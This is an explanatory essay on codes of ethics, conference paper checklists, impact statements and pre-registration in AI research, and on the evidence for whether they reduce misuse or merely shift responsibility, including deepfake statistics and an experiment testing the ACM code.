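# Self-governance, checklists and pre-registration in AI research and the evidence for their effect

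## What the tools are and how AI research came to use them

Self-governance in AI research is the set of rules that researchers, conferences and companies set for themselves without being legally required to. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, call it "governance from within" when a scientific community runs it. The rules take the form of codes of ethics, checklists, statements about social impact, ethics reviews, risk assessments, public records of research plans and company commitments. Some are mainly meant to make published results reliable, while others are meant to keep research from hurting people. The latter usually address misuse, which is the deliberate use of research results, code or models to cause harm. Misuse is hard to rule out in advance because much AI research is dual use, meaning it can serve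 both good and bad ends. For example, a program that draws realistic faces can help a film studio or a blackmailer.

### The tools

A code of ethics is a written statement of duties that a professional body or conference expects its members or authors to follow. The current code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, dates from 2018. It is meant for everyone who works in computing, including students, and serves as both guidance and a basis for remedies when someone violates it (ACM, 2018). Under Principle 4.2, a violation is inconsistent with ACM membership, and enforcement starts when someone files a complaint with ACM against a member. The procedure therefore poses little risk to researchers who belong to neither ACM nor one of its special interest groups.

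The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, has its own code, which binds authors and organisers. Most of its provisions on harm to society are duties to consider or communicate a risk, such as the use of the technology to injure people or impersonate public figures. The conference also does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. An author who breaks the code risks rejection. Under the current main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), the conference may also revoke a paper's published status, inform the author's home institution or impose sanctions at future conferences.

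A paper checklist is a fixed list of questions about methods, ethics and impact that authors answer when they submit a paper. An impact statement is a passage in the paper where authors describe how their work could help or harm society. Reviewers who see an ethical problem can raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to ethics review, where other people examine only that problem.

Prunkl and colleagues point out that the research is over by the time a paper is submitted, so any intervention at that stage comes after the fact. In early-stage risk assessment, someone examines the possible harms before the team collects data or builds the system. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, already work at this stage, but they focus on harm to the participants and much less on what other people later do with the results. Some research funders do consider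 later effects, but their forms mostly invite applicants to describe benefits, and applicants who want the money have little reason to volunteer the dangers.

Researchers pre-register a study by depositing a public, time-stamped record of their hypotheses and methods before they know the results. A pre-analysis plan is a more detailed version that fixes which statistical analyses they will run and how. In a registered report, a journal or conference reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before the results exist. All three are meant to prevent p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that happens to give a statistically significant result. Pre-registration addresses misuse only indirectly, if at all, because a pre-registered study can still produce something dangerous. AI venues have so far tried pre-registration mostly in pilots.

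Companies also make voluntary commitments about their own products. The most elaborate are frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for what safeguards a company should apply when a model reaches certain capabilities.

| Tool | Who applies it | When | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Professional societies and conferences | At any time; NeurIPS authors declare conformity at submission | Complaint and possible loss of membership (ACM); rejection or later sanctions (NeurIPS) |
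| Paper checklist | Authors fill it in, reviewers read it | At submission | Rejection without review if it is missing |
| Impact statement | Authors write it, reviewers check it | At submission | Reviewers may object; NeurIPS in 2020 ruled out rejection on this ground alone |
| Ethics flag and ethics review | Reviewers flag, ethics reviewers comment | During peer review | In extreme cases the programme chairs reject the paper |
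| Early-stage risk assessment | Review boards, funders, research teams | Before data collection or construction | No approval or no grant where a board or funder demands it; otherwise nothing |
| Pre-registration | Researchers; journals or conferences for registered reports | Before the results exist | Usually nothing formal, but readers can compare the paper with the plan |
| Company commitments | The company itself | Mostly before a model's release | Public criticism, unless a law adds a penalty |

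The penalties in the right-hand column are uneven. The firmest automatic penalty for authors is for a missing form. Penalties for harm a paper might cause depend on someone's judgement, and conferences reserve them for extreme cases.

### From a 2018 proposal to a compulsory checklist

The proposal behind the impact statement appeared in 2018 as a blog post from a group in the ACM Future of Computing Academy, and later as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). The group complained that computing researchers habitually advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms. They proposed using existing peer review to correct this, with reviewers requiring papers and grant proposals to address all reasonable impacts, both positive and negative, and to support their claims with evidence. As a first test of what was "reasonable", they suggested that researchers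 address any harm relevant to their paper that the media had widely reported.

Under the proposal from Hecht and colleagues, a paper likely to do more harm than good could still be published, but it should outline technology or policy that could offset the harm. Reviewers were to be stricter with grant proposals, because the group argued that taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. The group also wanted researchers who kept choosing antisocial projects to be marked down in hiring and promotion, which conferences do not control. They expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought that would still be better than saying nothing.

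NeurIPS started with a different problem, which was that researchers often could not reproduce each other's results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the conference's 2019 programme, which combined a policy that encouraged authors to share code, a challenge in which outside teams tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a reproducibility checklist. Much of the checklist came from one that the journal *Nature* uses for the life sciences, and the idea goes back to the lists that pilots go through before take-off. The organisers tried the checklist on the final versions of the 2018 papers and in 2019 required it for both submissions and final versions.

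The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Some of this rise was probably field-wide rather than an effect of the programme, since another large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, reached 67% in 2019 under its own policy. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper. About 40% of authors declared that they had supplied code at submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may not have looked for the code. Pineau and colleagues reported no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of the work.

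The impact statement followed in 2020, when NeurIPS told authors to include a "Broader Impact" section outside the page limit (NeurIPS, 2020). Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the discussion did not apply. Reviewers had to check whether the section was adequate, but no paper would be rejected solely because of it. The organisers pointed authors to guidance, including the essay by Hecht and colleagues, and supplied sample phrases with blanks for the positive and negative effects. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), an analysis of the resulting statements, notes that researchers had little warning or guidance, and that some may have confused the new requirement with the older kind of impact statement that concentrates on benefits.

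The free-standing section was required for one year. In March 2021 the incoming programme chairs replaced it with the NeurIPS Paper Checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explain that authors had wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. The checklist combined the 2019 reproducibility questions with questions on ethics and social impact. Authors could now discuss harm wherever it fitted, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The chairs put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see it while writing. Their stated aim was for authors to think about the weak points and possible harms of their work, "hopefully address" them, and at least document them.

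Language technology researchers soon had their own version, the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which ACL Rolling Review uses for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The programme chairs of a 2022 ACL conference developed it with the editors of the reviewing system, drawing largely on the 2021 NeurIPS list. Besides limitations, data, experiments and human participants, it covers the "potential risks" of the work, such as malicious use, privacy and dual use. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, but papers that systematically lack both justifications and pointers to the relevant passages face desk rejection (rejection without review). Authors hand in the checklist at the end, but ACL Rolling Review advises them to look at it early because it will probably improve how they do the research.

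### What authors have to answer

The NeurIPS 2026 paper template contains sixteen questions. Authors answer each with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The first eight questions cover the science: claims, limitations, proofs, reproducibility, code, experimental details, statistics and computing resources. Three questions in the middle relate most directly to misuse. Later ones cover licences, documentation, human subjects and the use of language models in the research.

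In Question 9, authors state whether their research conforms "in every respect" with the NeurIPS code of ethics. Those who answer "No" should explain the special circumstances, and "N/A" means that the authors have not reviewed the code.

Question 10 is whether the paper discusses both the positive and the negative effects that the work could have on society. Examples of negative effects include disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. Under the guidance, whether a paper needs to mention a harm depends on how directly the work could lead to it. A paper that improves the quality of image generators may properly point out that people could use them to make deepfakes (realistic fake images of identifiable people), but one that presents a general method for training neural networks need not mention that the method would also train a deepfake model faster.

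Question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a "high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the web. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines that users must accept, access restrictions and safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and asks authors for a good-faith effort.

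NeurIPS added Question 11, on safeguards, after 2022. Its 2022 guidelines mentioned restricted release only as one possible remedy under the heading of negative impacts. NeurIPS has since softened its guidance that authors who identify a harm "should" discuss ways to reduce it, changing the word to "could". It has also removed a reminder that foundational research can affect society.

Answering "No" to a question on the NeurIPS checklist is generally not grounds for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for candour about limitations and harms. A paper submitted without the checklist is desk rejected. The template warns that reviewers will view a "No" unfavourably on two questions about scientific reliability: whether the abstract and introduction match what the paper delivers, and whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce the main experiments. The questions on social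 impact and safeguards carry no such warning, although an actual breach of the code of ethics can still get a paper rejected.

The leniency is sensible because authors would learn to write "Yes" if "No" led to rejection. But it also means that a completed checklist shows very little except that someone filled it in. In a few minutes, an author can achieve surface compliance, satisfying the form of the requirement without doing what it was meant to bring about.

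### Reporting, research conduct and misuse

People who say that one of these tools works may mean that papers disclose more about methods, limitations and possible harms. They may also mean that researchers act differently, for example by dropping a dataset, withholding a model, adding a safeguard or picking another project. Or they may mean that there is less misuse in the world, which is presumably what the public cares about. Disclosure is by far the easiest to measure, because one only has to read the papers. To show less misuse, one would have to count harmful acts and compare them with what would have happened without the tool.

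A tool can also allow responsibility shifting, which means moving the duty to prevent harm, or the blame for it, to another party without reducing the harm. For example, an author who has published a warning about misuse can say that any further action is up to the companies, the platforms or the police.

A paper can report a risk of misuse without proposing a way to reduce it. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) helped to establish the technique behind many current image generators, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Its Broader Impact section names fake images and videos of high-profile figures for political purposes as a known malicious use, and concedes that "generative models such as ours make the process easier". It adds that better models may remove the flaws by which people detect fakes. This is good reporting, better than the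 sample phrases that NeurIPS had offered, and it would justify a "Yes" to today's Question 10. But the section mentions no safeguard and no change to the project.

Five years later, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people. They were hosted on Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites for sharing AI models, and had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The variants examined adapt Stable Diffusion, which uses the diffusion technique, and Flux, both families of freely downloadable image generators. Of 2,000 variants analysed more closely, 96% targeted women, and the descriptions of many indicated that they were meant for making sexual images without consent. The 2020 warning had concerned political figures, but some of these targets were Instagram users with fewer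 than 10,000 followers. A person could make a variant in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 pictures and a consumer-grade computer.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of harm, since one download can yield thousands of images or none. The figures also don't prove that the 2020 statement had no effect, because nobody knows what the count would be without it. They do show that misuse can occur on a very large scale even when reporting is accurate. A NeurIPS requirement applies only to people who submit papers to NeurIPS, so it doesn't cover somebody who adapts a public model at home with 20 photographs of a classmate.

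## Why such tools might reduce misuse, and why they might only shift responsibility

A form, a code of conduct or a review can reduce misuse only by changing what researchers do. Someone has to notice that the work could be misused and make a different choice because of it, and that choice has to make misuse harder. Others must also not supply an equivalent soon afterwards, because a misuser who can get one next month has lost very little. If any of these conditions fails, misuse stays as it was, however candid the paper is about the risks.

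### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Of 1,000 projects submitted to a conference, 50 are misusable. The authors recognise the risk in half of them (25) and change a fifth of those (5). Every change makes misuse harder, but in half of the cases another group publishes the equivalent anyway:

50 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 projects

So the tool makes a difference to 5% of the misusable projects, on assumptions that are not especially gloomy.

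| Link | Assumed share | Projects affected if the share rises by ten percentage points | Projects affected if the share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors recognise the risk | 50% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Authors change a project whose risk they recognise | 20% | 3.75 | 12.5 |
| Nobody else publishes the equivalent | 50% | 3.0 | 5.0 |

With these numbers, the most useful improvement would be to get more researchers who recognise a risk to change their project. Checklists and impact statements mostly help researchers recognise risks, and even perfect recognition would only double the result. To get more projects changed, a conference or funder would have to reduce what researchers lose by changing a project or increase what they lose by not changing it, for instance by giving authors credit for a model they withhold.

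The links also affect each other. Suppose a better form leads authors to recognize a risk in 40 projects instead of 25, but they see only a slight risk in the extra 15 and change one in twenty of those. The result then rises from 2.5 to about 2.9, not to the 4 that multiplying the shares would give. False alarms also lead to needless changes. If authors see a danger in a tenth of the 950 harmless projects and change a fifth of those, they alter 19 harmless projects alongside 5 misusable ones.

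The example assumes that every change makes misuse harder, which is optimistic. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that publication can help both attackers and defenders. In computer security, a vendor can often fix a published flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, so secrecy may leave everyone less safe. Shevlane and Dafoe expect openness to bring weaker security benefits in AI, where a comparable fix may not exist. They also list intermediate choices, such as publishing the basic insight but not the code, or the code but not the trained network. Such partial release mainly hinders people with little skill. In their analysis, those who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

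Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Two master's students at Brown University gave this argument some support when they rebuilt GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had decided to release only in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe nevertheless want researchers to set this argument aside and ask which choice they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That is good advice for setting a norm, but anyone measuring the effect of a single conference's rule still has to count similar work that others publish anyway.

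Both views can be true, depending on how many groups follow the norm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three laboratories could each produce the same dangerous tool and decide independently whether to do so. If each has a 20% chance of holding back, the chance that all three do is 0.8%. If each has a 90% chance, it rises to 73%. When substitutes are easy to make, restraint therefore achieves almost nothing if only a minority of laboratories practise it, but becomes valuable once nearly all do.

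### The case for self-governance

Supporters of self-governance usually argue first from expertise and speed. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) summarises their view that industry is often best placed to respond quickly to technical change and to set norms that suit the context. The same argument can apply to conferences. A reviewer who works on image generation can judge whether a method would help a blackmailer, and programme chairs can revise a checklist each year, while a legislature usually needs longer.

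Norms can also apply where laws do not. A large conference applies its rules to authors from every country, including those with no AI legislation, and doctoral students may take the habits they learn there into companies. Employees who share a norm can sometimes enforce it themselves. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), otherwise a severe critique of ethics guidelines, mentions that Google withdrew from Maven, a US military project, after its staff protested. Hagendorff adds that the company may also have been worried about its reputation, but norms can influence companies through such worries too.

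In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out four dimensions of responsible innovation, which give a fuller account of what good self-governance would involve. Anticipation means exploring what research might lead to, without claiming to predict it. Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and purposes. Inclusion means involving members of the public and others with a stake in the outcome. Responsiveness is the capacity to change direction when values or circumstances call for it.

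Anticipation and inclusion should help people recognise risks, while responsiveness means changing course once they have recognised them. The NeurIPS checklist covers anticipation fairly well, but it gives outsiders no role and leaves responsiveness to the author. Genus and Stirling make a similar criticism of the wider responsible innovation movement in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They argue that its writers have neglected accountability and say little about who has the power to make an institution change course.

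### Competition, free riding and missing sanctions

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think that customers, liability law and regulation give AI companies weaker reasons to make safe products than companies in most industries have. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Testing takes time and money, and a company that delays may lose the advantage of being first. Each company may then invest less in safety than it would like to, even if all of them would prefer a more careful industry.

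The same structure produces free riding. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry, but that developer would bear only part of the loss. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls voluntary restraint fragile because a developer that slows down while competitors advance risks being eliminated. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) applies the reasoning to individuals. A programmer who refuses unethical work can be replaced by one who accepts it, so the programmer who refuses loses the job without stopping the work.

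Academic authors have a milder version of the problem. They gain readers and citations when others can use their code and models, and conferences have long encouraged them to share both. Since the NeurIPS checklist is stricter about reproducibility than about safeguards, an author who holds something back for safety may look less rigorous than one who releases everything.

Hagendorff mainly criticises AI ethics guidelines for lacking sanctions. After comparing 21 major guidelines, Hagendorff answers "No, most often not" to the question of whether they affect decisions in AI development. Violators may lose reputation or a membership, but both are weak threats. Hagendorff quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". The guidelines also focus on problems that have a technical remedy. Accountability, privacy and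 fairness each appear in about 80% of them, while hardly any discuss political abuse through automated propaganda or deepfakes.

This evidence does not fully support the answer. Hagendorff compared what the guidelines contain, but relied mainly on sociological theory and a single test of the ACM code to judge their effect on behaviour. Most of the guidelines were broad principles from governments, companies and associations. A conference that can reject a paper has more leverage over its authors than such principles have over an industry. But the criticism still applies to the parts of a checklist where an author can write anything without consequence.

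Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI with medicine, where professional ethics has had more success. Doctors share the aim of patient health, have a long tradition of conduct, and can lose their licence. Software developers need no licence, and neither ACM nor the engineers' association IEEE can stop anyone from practising. Medicine shows that a profession can govern itself effectively if its decisions have legal force.

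### Replies to the critics

Competition does not rule out cooperation. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make it likelier:

- the developers trust each other
- they gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a developer loses little by cooperating when others do not
- it gains little by defecting when others cooperate
- they all lose a lot if everyone defects

A conference rule meets some of these conditions better than a company pledge. All authors fill out the same form by the same deadline, so answering honestly puts nobody at much of a disadvantage as long as reviewers don't punish it. Askell and colleagues also concede that being first is sometimes no advantage, since late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. The pressure to cut corners is weaker in those cases.

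Other replies add compulsion. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* proposes a mandatory code and national registers for developers of riskier systems. An employer would then gain little by replacing a developer who refused to break the code, because the replacement would be bound by it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would place an insurer at the centre of the industry's self-regulation, so that firms would have a reason to police each other because they share exposure to a disaster. The European Union's AI Act already combines self-regulation with compulsion. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice that industry helps to write, while public authorities enforce the law. Providers still have considerable discretion in interpreting their duties.

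These proposals work by making rules less voluntary, which concedes much of the critics' case. Outside verification is the hardest part to do without. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that several ways of proving how an AI system is being run are meaningful only if a trusted third party checks the proof. An industry could set up such a body itself, but companies that only promise to behave well have not done so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) adds that even well-intentioned companies may fail at measures that need coordinated action. The chemical industry has a longer record than AI for testing how far firms free-ride on a voluntary code.

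### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a well-intentioned researcher with no competitors faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is partly because people and institutions have by then adjusted to the technology, and those with an interest in its survival obstruct effective control.

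The early half of the dilemma makes misuse harder to recognise. The 2020 diffusion paper, for instance, warned of political deepfakes but not of sexual ones. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) suggests that such misjudgements are common because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people, so no single person has enough of it to see what should be done. An expert in neural networks may know nothing about how harassment works on social media, and a victims' adviser may never have heard of diffusion models. A longer form doesn't help much if the person filling it in lacks the relevant knowledge.

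Researchers complete a submission checklist when the project is already hard to change but evidence of harm is not yet available. They can usually still make the important decision of how to release the code, data and model, and the checklist probably has its best chance of affecting misuse by influencing that decision.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma made control hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also stresses, although people often cite it as if it did. Genus and Stirling recount several of his remedies. Decision-makers can learn from similar past technologies without knowing everything about the new one. They can keep several options open and prefer "corrigible", or reversible, choices. They can also look for a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken.

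Collingridge's reasoning gives AI researchers a rule they can use even when they cannot foresee the misuse. If two forms of release are otherwise about equally useful, it favours starting with the reversible one. A team that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw access when problems appear, but a team that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, cannot recall the copies. Collingridge also named competition as an obstacle, because rivals tend to rush to develop one approach and stop looking at alternatives.

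### How a duty can move without the harm shrinking

So far, the worry has been that the tools do too little. Critics also say that a tool can relieve the people who use it of a duty they should have kept. That charge combines several claims:

1. So many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say whose duty it was to prevent it.
2. The tool gives one of them a document to cite as proof of having done enough.
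3. The duty passes to people who are less able or less willing to prevent the harm.
4. Those who passed it on then do less than before, or outsiders stop pressing them.

If only the first three are true, the tool is useless but does no damage. The fourth would make it harmful.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which moral responsibility becomes diffuse because many people contribute to a decision. Helen Nissenbaum later counted it among four barriers to accountability in computing, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) recounts. In AI, for example, a sexual deepfake may depend on the researchers who invented the method, the company that trained the base model, the person who adapted it, the website that hosts the adaptation and the user who typed the request. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes the same problem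 inside companies, where engineers focus on product quality and managers on revenue, which can leave nobody responsible for the wider effects.

However, a person's duty does not shrink just because others also contributed to the harm. The deepfake's maker can be fully to blame while the website is also at fault for hosting the tool. Hagendorff cites a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi to hold everyone who causally contributed to such an outcome accountable. People shift responsibility when they treat someone else's duty as a reason to drop their own.

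A completed checklist makes it easier for authors and conferences to shift responsibility. The author can say that reviewers accepted the answers, and the conference can say that the author declared compliance with its code. Both statements can be true even if nobody did anything to prevent harm. The risk is greatest where an answer takes no effort and nobody checks it. But an author who signed a specific, false statement about safeguards is easier to hold to account than one who made no statement. Whether a form protects or exposes its signatory therefore depends on how precise the statement is and whether someone checks it against the facts.

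Conferences make authors responsible for considering misuse, and authors can pass that responsibility on to users through usage guidelines. Someone who wants to make deepfakes of a classmate can accept those guidelines with one click. Responsibility sometimes falls on the person who was harmed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that when end users help design a system, others can shift the blame to them after a harm. *The Conscience Fallacy* discusses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a related injustice in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled.

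Responsibility can also shift upwards. Yuan, Vanea and colleagues (2020), in *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers*, object that the usual ways of improving ethical oversight leave all the ethical reflection to review boards. A researcher may then treat approval as settling the ethical questions. Yuan and colleagues recommend ethics training for researchers instead. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) makes the opposite complaint, that codes aimed at individual developers turn attention away from the organisations and business models that constrain them.

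**Ethics washing.** *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the researcher Ben Wagner, who thought companies were increasingly using ethics as an "easy" or "soft" alternative to law. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes how ethics can become little more than published values while product plans and release dates determine decisions. Frontier AI companies are especially open to suspicion of ethics washing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of their voluntary commitments as "failing" because the companies alone write the commitments, report on compliance and revise the terms.

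It is hard to prove that a particular code delayed a particular law, and a firm that adopts a safeguard for publicity may still stop some misuse with it. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* maintains that the most committed firms have gone beyond ethics washing and changed their practices, though it also notes that several companies have asked for government oversight in high-risk areas. Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against dismissing ethics altogether, since moral philosophy can also help judge whether self-regulation is adequate. The accusation of ethics washing is most convincing when a company cites its own code as a reason against outside checks.

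Moral licensing is the idea in psychology that people who have just done something good feel freer to behave badly. An author who has written a thoughtful impact statement might then feel easier about releasing the model. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of the research, concludes that people are more likely to behave consistently when they think about their values in the abstract, and more likely to give themselves license when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. Ticking boxes would therefore look risky, since it draws attention to concrete accomplishments.

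However, the evidence for licensing is shaky. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated randomly chosen studies from the literature online, with samples 2.5 times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but 8% of the repetitions. Of the repetitions, 20% showed the opposite (good behaviour followed by more good behaviour) and 72% showed neither effect. *Licensing via Credentials* reports that earlier estimates of the effect shrink when statisticians correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results, in one analysis to slightly below zero.

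Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer an explanation for the failures. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they found a licensing effect of about half a standard deviation when other people observed the participants, and none when nobody did. People may behave worse after a good deed because it has improved their reputation with others, rather than because it has eased their own conscience. If so, online studies would miss the effect because nobody is watching the participants. But the comparison is between different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

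Authors are only partly observed, since reviewers read their checklists but seldom see what they do later. None of these experiments on moral licensing involved research ethics forms, so moral licensing is currently a weak reason to expect checklists to make researchers more careless. Ethics washing is a more plausible way for a tool to do damage, because it requires only that a company find an ethics code useful when arguing with legislators.

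### When a transfer is legitimate

Passing on a duty is reasonable if the recipient can act better, but a warning transfers very little of it if the recipient can do nothing. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually cannot repair everyone's copy, so telling the vendor is the most useful thing to do. The vendor knows the code, can issue a fix and will lose customers by ignoring the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Building owners had no easy fix, because they would have had to give up master keys.

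The same test applies to duties in AI research. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), from a German community of physicists, makes researchers who use AI responsible for checking its output, which is sensible because they know their subject and want the results to be right. Making users responsible for not misusing a model makes less sense, because the user may be the person who intends the harm. A website that hosts models is a better choice because it can see what people upload, remove it and ban the uploader, none of which the inventor of the underlying method can do.

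Handing a duty to someone better able to prevent misuse helps only if they are likely enough to act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an author would certainly act and could prevent 5 of every 100 misuses, while a hosting site could prevent 40 but might not act. Handing the duty to the site prevents more misuse only if the site's chance of acting is above 5/40, or one in eight. A legitimate transfer therefore also requires that the recipient knows about the duty and has some reason to carry it out. In many cases both can keep the duty, which is safer than giving it to only one of them.

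### How to tell shifting from reduction

The two accounts predict different observations.

| What to observe | If the tool reduces misuse | If it only shifts responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' choices | More teams alter, restrict or abandon risky projects | The same projects appear with longer warnings |
| The party that receives the duty | It gets usable information and acts on it, for example by removing models | It gets a clause in a licence and behaves as before |
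| Explanations after a harm | People can name the precautions they took | Each party cites the duty of another |
| Misuse, compared with a similar setting without the tool | It falls | It stays the same |

In practice, researchers can best judge a shift in responsibility by checking whether the party that receives it does more work. If authors do less after a rule is introduced and hosting sites do correspondingly more, the responsibility has moved for a good reason, but if nobody does more, authors have merely shed it. Counts of misuse would be more direct evidence, but they can mislead. A new reporting rule can raise recorded misuse simply because more people report it. Misuse of a restricted model can also fall while people switch to an unrestricted equivalent, so the count must include misuse of the substitutes.

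## Experiments with codes of ethics and checklists

Giving a code or checklist to a random subset of people and comparing them with the rest is the most reliable way to find out whether it changes what people do. Hardly anyone has done this with AI researchers, so the best evidence comes from software developers, animal researchers and surgeons. These experiments tested whether people decide, report or work differently after receiving a code or checklist, but none measured misuse.

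### The ACM code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants had to imagine they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, and told the rest that it was based on the ACM code. The second group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in another tab.

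Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, or vignettes, and for each one picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. Seven vignettes came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of corporate codes. Topics included collecting user data and being honest with customers. One vignette resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut their emissions only when it detected an official test.

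The two groups did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either the students or the professionals. The researchers also tracked whether students had looked at the page with the code. Excluding the two students who apparently had not looked at it did not change the result.

However, the experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. It had 49 professionals with the code and 56 without. By a rough calculation, a standard test on groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a shift in the share choosing an action from 50% to about 76%. For the students (29 with the code and 34 without), the shift would have to be to about 83%. The researchers rightly corrected for 11 comparisons, which makes detection harder still. On the vignette about user data, 28% of the students with the code chose the first action, against 44% of those without. Among professionals,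 the figures were 31% and 39%. These gaps could be due to chance or to a real effect that the experiment was unable to confirm.

Some dilemmas also left little room for the code of ethics to improve answers. In one, a developer could take data home on a personal drive or stay late at work, and 59 of the 63 students chose to stay.

The control group had just been told that the company cared about ethical standards, so McNamara and colleagues measured what the ACM code adds to a general reminder rather than to no prompt at all. The reminder may have improved everyone's answers, and the wording of the code may not matter much. If so, a conference could get the same benefit from a one-sentence reminder.

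Another weakness is that the choices were hypothetical. People in pilot interviews were uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions, so the researchers asked about intentions instead. It is easier to choose the ethical option in a questionnaire than at work, where there are deadlines. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software workers, 14 of the 22 respondents who prioritised meeting deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations. Some developers also can't act on their concerns. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites research on engineers who noticed ethical problems in a neighbouring stage of the AI supply chain but often lacked the power to deal with them.

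All this suggests that a code would have even less effect in practice than in a questionnaire. But a code may also help in a way a questionnaire cannot measure, by giving employees something to cite when they refuse an order.

After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them was willing to build the test-evading software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students were willing, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). Among the professionals, only one of whom mentioned the scandal, 42 of 105 would have built it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if someone shows them how their choices resemble notorious cases.

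That is worth testing, but students were not randomly assigned to know about the Volkswagen case. Those who knew about it may already have followed the news more closely or cared more about ethics. They may also have recognised the vignette as a question with a known right answer.

McNamara and colleagues list eight earlier studies of codes in other fields. In six of them, people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and the other two found no significant effect. The most relevant to misuse is a 1996 study by Susan Harrington of employees who worked with information systems. It found that codes of conduct did little to deter abuses such as breaking into computers or writing viruses, and that a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

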